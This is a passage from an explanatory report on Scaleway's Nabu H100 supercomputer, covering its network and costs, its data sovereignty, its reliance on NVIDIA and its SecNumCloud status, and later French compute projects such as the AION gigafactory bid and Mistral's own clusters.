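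These are rough guides, mainly because the instances have a far slower network. Scaleway's *H100-SXM GPU Instances* gives a maximum of 20 gigabits per second, while a Nabu node has 3,200. For a model of Helium's size in a 16-bit format, the corrections that nodes combine after each training step come to about 14 GB. Sending that much data once takes 0.035 seconds over Nabu's network and 5.6 seconds over the instances' network. Helium's final run needed about two seconds of computing per step if Kyutai used 256 GPUs, so on instances the GPUs would have spent most of their time waiting for data. A customer could fine-tune a model on one instance but could not sensibly join 100 of them to replace Nabu.

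Nabu's network and shared storage should make it more expensive per GPU than an instance. But a customer who commits to hundreds of GPUs for a year or more would normally expect a discount on the by-the-minute rate. The date also matters, because the list price is from 2026 and H100s were new and scarce in 2023. It's hard to tell which of these effects was largest.

Nabu's purchase price gives another way to estimate what Scaleway had to charge. Spread over four years, €64 million comes to €1.80 per GPU-hour if the GPUs are always in use, or €3.00 at the 60% use that López-Rauhut and colleagues assumed. Their energy estimate works out to 1.6 kilowatt-hours per GPU-hour, which would add 16 cents if electricity cost 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. At 60% use, the total is almost exactly the 2026 list price, and it excludes staff, the building and borrowing. Selling whole clusters on long contracts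 therefore makes sense, because the customer then pays for the idle hours.

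## Did it make French AI more independent?

Nabu gave French AI developers a large machine under French ownership, but nearly all of its technology came from American companies, above all NVIDIA. In iliad Group's press pack of September 2023, Xavier Niel gave two reasons for buying it. He said that "in order to protect our data, we need platforms located within our borders," and that companies need supercomputers to compete in AI. He wanted to turn Scaleway into a European champion by giving it a supercomputer.

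People in this debate use "sovereignty" to mean keeping data out of reach of foreign law, having a local company own and run the machine, or being able to make the chips and software. Nabu did best on ownership and worst on chips and software.

### Whose law reaches the data?

Keeping data in France does not by itself protect it from foreign governments. The usual worry is the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law that requires cloud companies under US jurisdiction to hand over data they control if served with a valid warrant or similar order, even if the data is stored abroad. American prosecutors could therefore demand files from an Amazon or Microsoft data centre in Paris. Another US law, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), lets intelligence agencies compel American providers to help them monitor foreigners abroad.

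So the owner's nationality matters more than the address. Scaleway's parent company is French, and US authorities would normally need the French government's help to get a customer's files. This protection is real, but Scaleway (2025) overstates it by calling itself "fully immune to extra-European laws". A foreign company can come under US jurisdiction if it does enough business in the United States. Scaleway (2024) extended one of its server products to 65 cities in 52 countries on six continents, and it is unclear whether an American court would consider any of that business enough. US authorities can also go directly to a customer with American operations, such as Hugging Face.

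Legal protection probably mattered little for the best-known models that Scaleway associates with Nabu. Kyutai and Mistral released Moshi and Mixtral for anyone to download, and Mistral also used CoreWeave, an American company. The protection would matter more to a hospital or ministry that wanted to train a model on confidential records.

### The certificate Scaleway is still waiting for

France has an official certification for this kind of protection, SecNumCloud, which the national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, awards to cloud services after an outside audit. ANSSI says that it lets providers assure users of protection against non-European laws. Scaleway's guide to the standard, *SecNumCloud*, says that to meet the legal conditions, a provider must be a European company whose capital is protected against non-European takeovers, and must never let data leave the EU. The audit for the current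 version, 3.2, covers close to 300 requirements.

Scaleway does not have the qualification. It began the process in January 2025 and hoped to finish by the end of that year, but in late October 2026 it still described the qualification as "not yet granted". It does hold HDS, the French certification for hosting health data, and ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security.

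The roadmap in Scaleway's *SecNumCloud qualification* starts with basic computing, storage and networking in a single zone in the Paris region. Ready-made software services and the company's other European zones come later. It is unclear whether the first round will include GPU clusters like Nabu.

The delay now matters more. Boero (2026) reports in *La norme de sécurité SecNumCloud 3.2 devient obligatoire pour les données* that an order from Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu made SecNumCloud 3.2 compulsory for private clouds that host the state's most sensitive data. Two French competitors, OVHcloud and Numspot, had qualified services by September, according to LeMagIT's *SecNumCloud* (2026). Scaleway's sister company Free Pro announced a qualification for its private cloud on 1 December. That does not help Scaleway, because each qualification covers one defined service, as Le Monde Informatique's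 *Free Pro décroche SecNumCloud 3.2 pour son cloud privé* (2026) notes.

SecNumCloud is also a poor guide to who makes the technology. According to ActuIA's *Orange Business obtains SecNumCloud security visa for its Cloud Avenue SecNum offering*, Orange and Capgemini have sought it for Bleu, a French-controlled cloud that offers Microsoft's services. A company can therefore qualify while running American software, but Scaleway, which writes much of its own cloud software, is still waiting to qualify.

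One Scaleway customer already divides its work between the two approaches. *Scaleway décroche un nouveau contrat dans l'intelligence artificielle souveraine* (Musset, 2026) reports that Haiku, a French start-up that makes software for lawyers, has chosen Scaleway to run its AI models. Haiku will keep its sensitive data with S3NS, a subsidiary of the French defence group Thales that runs Google's cloud technology in France. It will send encrypted client documents to Scaleway and delete them there after processing.

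### Who owns and runs it?

Nabu's owner, Iliad, is French. OpCore, which operates the building, used to belong entirely to Iliad. EDF, the French state electricity company, now describes OpCore as a joint venture between Iliad and funds managed by InfraVia Capital Partners, a Paris investment firm.

The main benefit of local ownership is control over who gets computing time. H100s were scarce in 2023, and an American cloud company could have given priority to larger American customers. Scaleway had good reasons to favour French customers, some of which Niel had funded. Kyutai got up to half of Nabu's capacity for nine months, which a new laboratory might have struggled to get elsewhere.

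French developers had alternatives to Nabu. Mistral was already using CoreWeave, and the state owned Jean Zay, although its large H100 extension only came in 2024. NVIDIA says Jean Zay has supported more than 150 start-ups, including Mistral and Hugging Face, and ran over 1,400 AI projects in 2024. French AI would not have stopped without Nabu, but Nabu added to the computing under French control when little of it was available for commercial training.

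This kind of independence also depends on Niel, who controls nearly all of Iliad and could sell Scaleway. If Scaleway obtains the SecNumCloud qualification, the rules on foreign takeovers will give customers some protection against a sale to a non-European buyer.

### Chips, network and software

NVIDIA designed Nabu's H100 GPUs, servers and network, supplied much of the software and helped install the system. Two other American companies, Intel and DDN, supplied the processors and storage, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the GPUs. Iliad owns the hardware, so NVIDIA can't simply take it back, but Scaleway relies on NVIDIA for software updates, spare parts and the next generation of chips. The US government already restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China and could in principle restrict sales to Europe too.

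On its SecNumCloud marketing page, Scaleway says that it controls "every technical link", from physical infrastructure to software, and that this removes any risk of foreign technological dependency. The claim is reasonable for products such as its file storage, which it developed in-house, but it isn't true of Nabu.

Discussing a later cluster with The Next Platform, Scaleway's Yann-Guirec Manac'h gave another reason for staying with NVIDIA, besides speed and having a single supplier to hold responsible. He said developers often have to adapt their training code to the network, but can ignore what happens underneath when they use NVIDIA's own libraries throughout.

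Mixing suppliers would not have made the machine much more European. The Next Platform names Arista, Cisco and Juniper as other possible network suppliers for that later cluster, and all three are American. No European company sold a GPU comparable to the H100 in 2023, so Scaleway could not realistically have built the cluster without relying heavily on American technology.

Critics can reply that each purchase of NVIDIA chips makes the next one harder to avoid. Developers write much of their GPU code for CUDA, NVIDIA's programming software, and moving it to another company's chips takes work. The more customers Scaleway attracts with NVIDIA's tools, the more reason it has to buy NVIDIA again. European officials also worry about the EU's wider dependence on foreign technology. The EU relies on other countries for over 80% of its key digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual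 property, according to Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026), an official EU page.

But the European Commission has accepted much the same compromise as Scaleway. CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe’s computing capacity* (2026) reports that the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, NVIDIA and Qualcomm to secure access to hardware for its own programme of very large AI data centres. Stan (2026) writes in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that "the chips remain American".

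Nabu did not reduce dependence on American chips, as critics rightly say. But renting from an American cloud would have meant the same dependence plus exposure to US law, so Nabu was still better than that.

### What Scaleway built next

In May 2024 Scaleway announced more than 1,000 additional H100s. The new cluster, which Hewlett Packard Enterprise helped build, used Spectrum-X, NVIDIA's version of the Ethernet networking common in ordinary data centres. Scaleway sold this capacity more flexibly than Nabu's, letting customers reserve from a few GPUs to several thousand, for a few days to several years.

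Scaleway also agreed to supply a large H100 cluster to H, a new Paris company whose founders included former Google DeepMind leaders. H was developing models that carry out tasks, and systems in which several AI models work together. Scaleway didn't disclose the cluster's size. It later listed H's Holo 1 among the models its infrastructure had supported.

Scaleway moved closer to NVIDIA in June 2025 when it joined DGX Cloud Lepton, a marketplace where developers can find GPUs from many cloud companies through one NVIDIA interface. Scaleway could now reach developers who had never heard of it. But this also put an American company between Scaleway and some of its customers, and US authorities can use the CLOUD Act to demand whatever data NVIDIA holds about them. Scaleway made its claim of full immunity in the press release announcing that it had joined, without explaining what information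 NVIDIA would receive.

The first clear move away from NVIDIA came in October 2026, when Scaleway announced a supercomputer in Sweden with MI355X GPUs from AMD, NVIDIA's main American competitor. HPE will supply an Ethernet network, Giga Computing the servers and VAST Data the storage platform. Bull, a French supercomputer maker, will assemble and install the system and maintain the hardware. One company will therefore still be responsible for much of the system, as Scaleway wanted in 2023, but this time that company is French.

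AMD's GPU software, ROCm, is also open, so outsiders can inspect and modify it more easily than CUDA. The AMD machine should give Scaleway more bargaining power with NVIDIA, although it replaces one American chip designer with another. Scaleway has not said how many GPUs the machine will have or when it will open.

Scaleway is also continuing to use NVIDIA GPUs. Telecompaper's *Scaleway plans GPU Zone in Denmark and supercomputer in Sweden* (2026) reports that the company plans to offer the B300, a newer NVIDIA GPU than the H100, in Copenhagen.

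### The gigafactory bid

Scaleway's most ambitious project is AION, a consortium that wants to build one of the EU's planned AI "gigafactories" in France. Scaleway's chief executive, Damien Lucas, says the initiative began in 2025. It was relaunched on a larger scale in May 2026, when EDF (2026) listed the main partners: the investment firm Ardian, Artefact, Bull, Capgemini, EDF, Iliad, Orange and Scaleway. Its supporters include Kyutai, Hugging Face and the European chip designers SiPearl and VSORA.

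In the same release, Iliad's chief executive, Thomas Reynaud, says that Europe can't depend on infrastructure "designed, financed and operated elsewhere". This is stricter than Niel's 2023 standard, which was mainly about location. Nabu would meet it on finance and operation but not on design.

Maddyness' *Iliad brings Orange, EDF, Hugging Face, Kyutai, Quandela and Artefact together* (2026) puts the cost at nearly €10 billion. Iliad is prepared to commit €4 billion of that, more than 60 times what it spent on Nabu. The first phase would have 100 megawatts of capacity, with an eventual target of one gigawatt. The Next Web's *French companies bid $10bn for one of the EU’s five planned AI* instead gives 200 megawatts, with computing power equivalent to more than 288,000 H100s, or about 283 Nabus.

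Nabu was a private investment that Scaleway had to recover from customers. For the gigafactory, Reynaud told reporters that Iliad wanted public orders worth several hundred million euros, not subsidies. The EU also plans for public bodies to buy computing time from the winning bidders. But Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) puts the EU's firm commitment at about €1 billion of the €30 billion headline investment. Member states are expected to match the €1 billion, and companies would have to find most of the rest.

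AION has not won anything yet. The call for tenders only opened on 30 July, although some reports in May described AION as having already bid. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), from the EU's supercomputing body, divides the competition into two lots. Lot 2 closed on 3 December 2026. Organisers extended the Lot 1 deadline to 4 February 2027 to give governments time to approve their contributions, and told all bidders to resubmit because of a technical problem. It is unclear which lot AION is aiming for and whether it has submitted a tender. Before the extension, the Commission expected to choose winners by early 2027.

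### Where does Mistral get its computing now?

Mistral, the most prominent company to have used Nabu, has been building its own computing capacity. In June 2025, NVIDIA said the first phase of Mistral's new platform would have 18,000 of its Blackwell GPUs, the generation after the H100. This is almost 18 times as many GPUs as Nabu has. Mistral planned to add more sites in 2026, and Maddyness reports that Mistral also intends to invest €1.2 billion in data centres in Sweden.

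Mistral is planning an even larger project, a 1.4-gigawatt campus near Paris, with NVIDIA, the French public investment bank Bpifrance, and MGX, an investment fund from the United Arab Emirates. Mistral will have more control over its computing than it had as Scaleway's customer, but it will still depend on NVIDIA's chips and will rely partly on foreign money.

It is unclear whether Mistral still rents anything from Scaleway. The two companies now compete to some extent, since Mistral also sells computing and both planned to offer GPUs on Lepton. Mistral was not in AION when the consortium presented its plans in May 2026, although Lucas said they were discussing it.

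Nabu may have helped Mistral when it could not yet afford a large cluster of its own. This would fit Niel's aim of building up a French AI industry, but Nabu did not make Scaleway the long-term host of France's best-known AI company.

### Is Nabu still running?

Nabu is probably still running, but Scaleway has not said so publicly. In August 2026, Scaleway listed "Nabuchodonosor 2023", with full specifications, among examples of clusters "we can build for you". Scaleway says there that AI leaders "are using" these clusters, but the evidence it gives is a remark by Arthur Mensch from November 2023 and the training of Moshi and Mixtral. None of this shows who, if anyone, uses the original machine today.

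Scaleway appears to have kept the GPUs in use. They were about three years old in autumn 2026, and the study of Moshi's footprint assumed a working life of four years. Scaleway still rents out H100s of the same type, and it raised the price of its eight-GPU servers in June 2026, which suggests there is still demand for them. It may have kept Nabu as one cluster for a large customer or divided it among several smaller ones.
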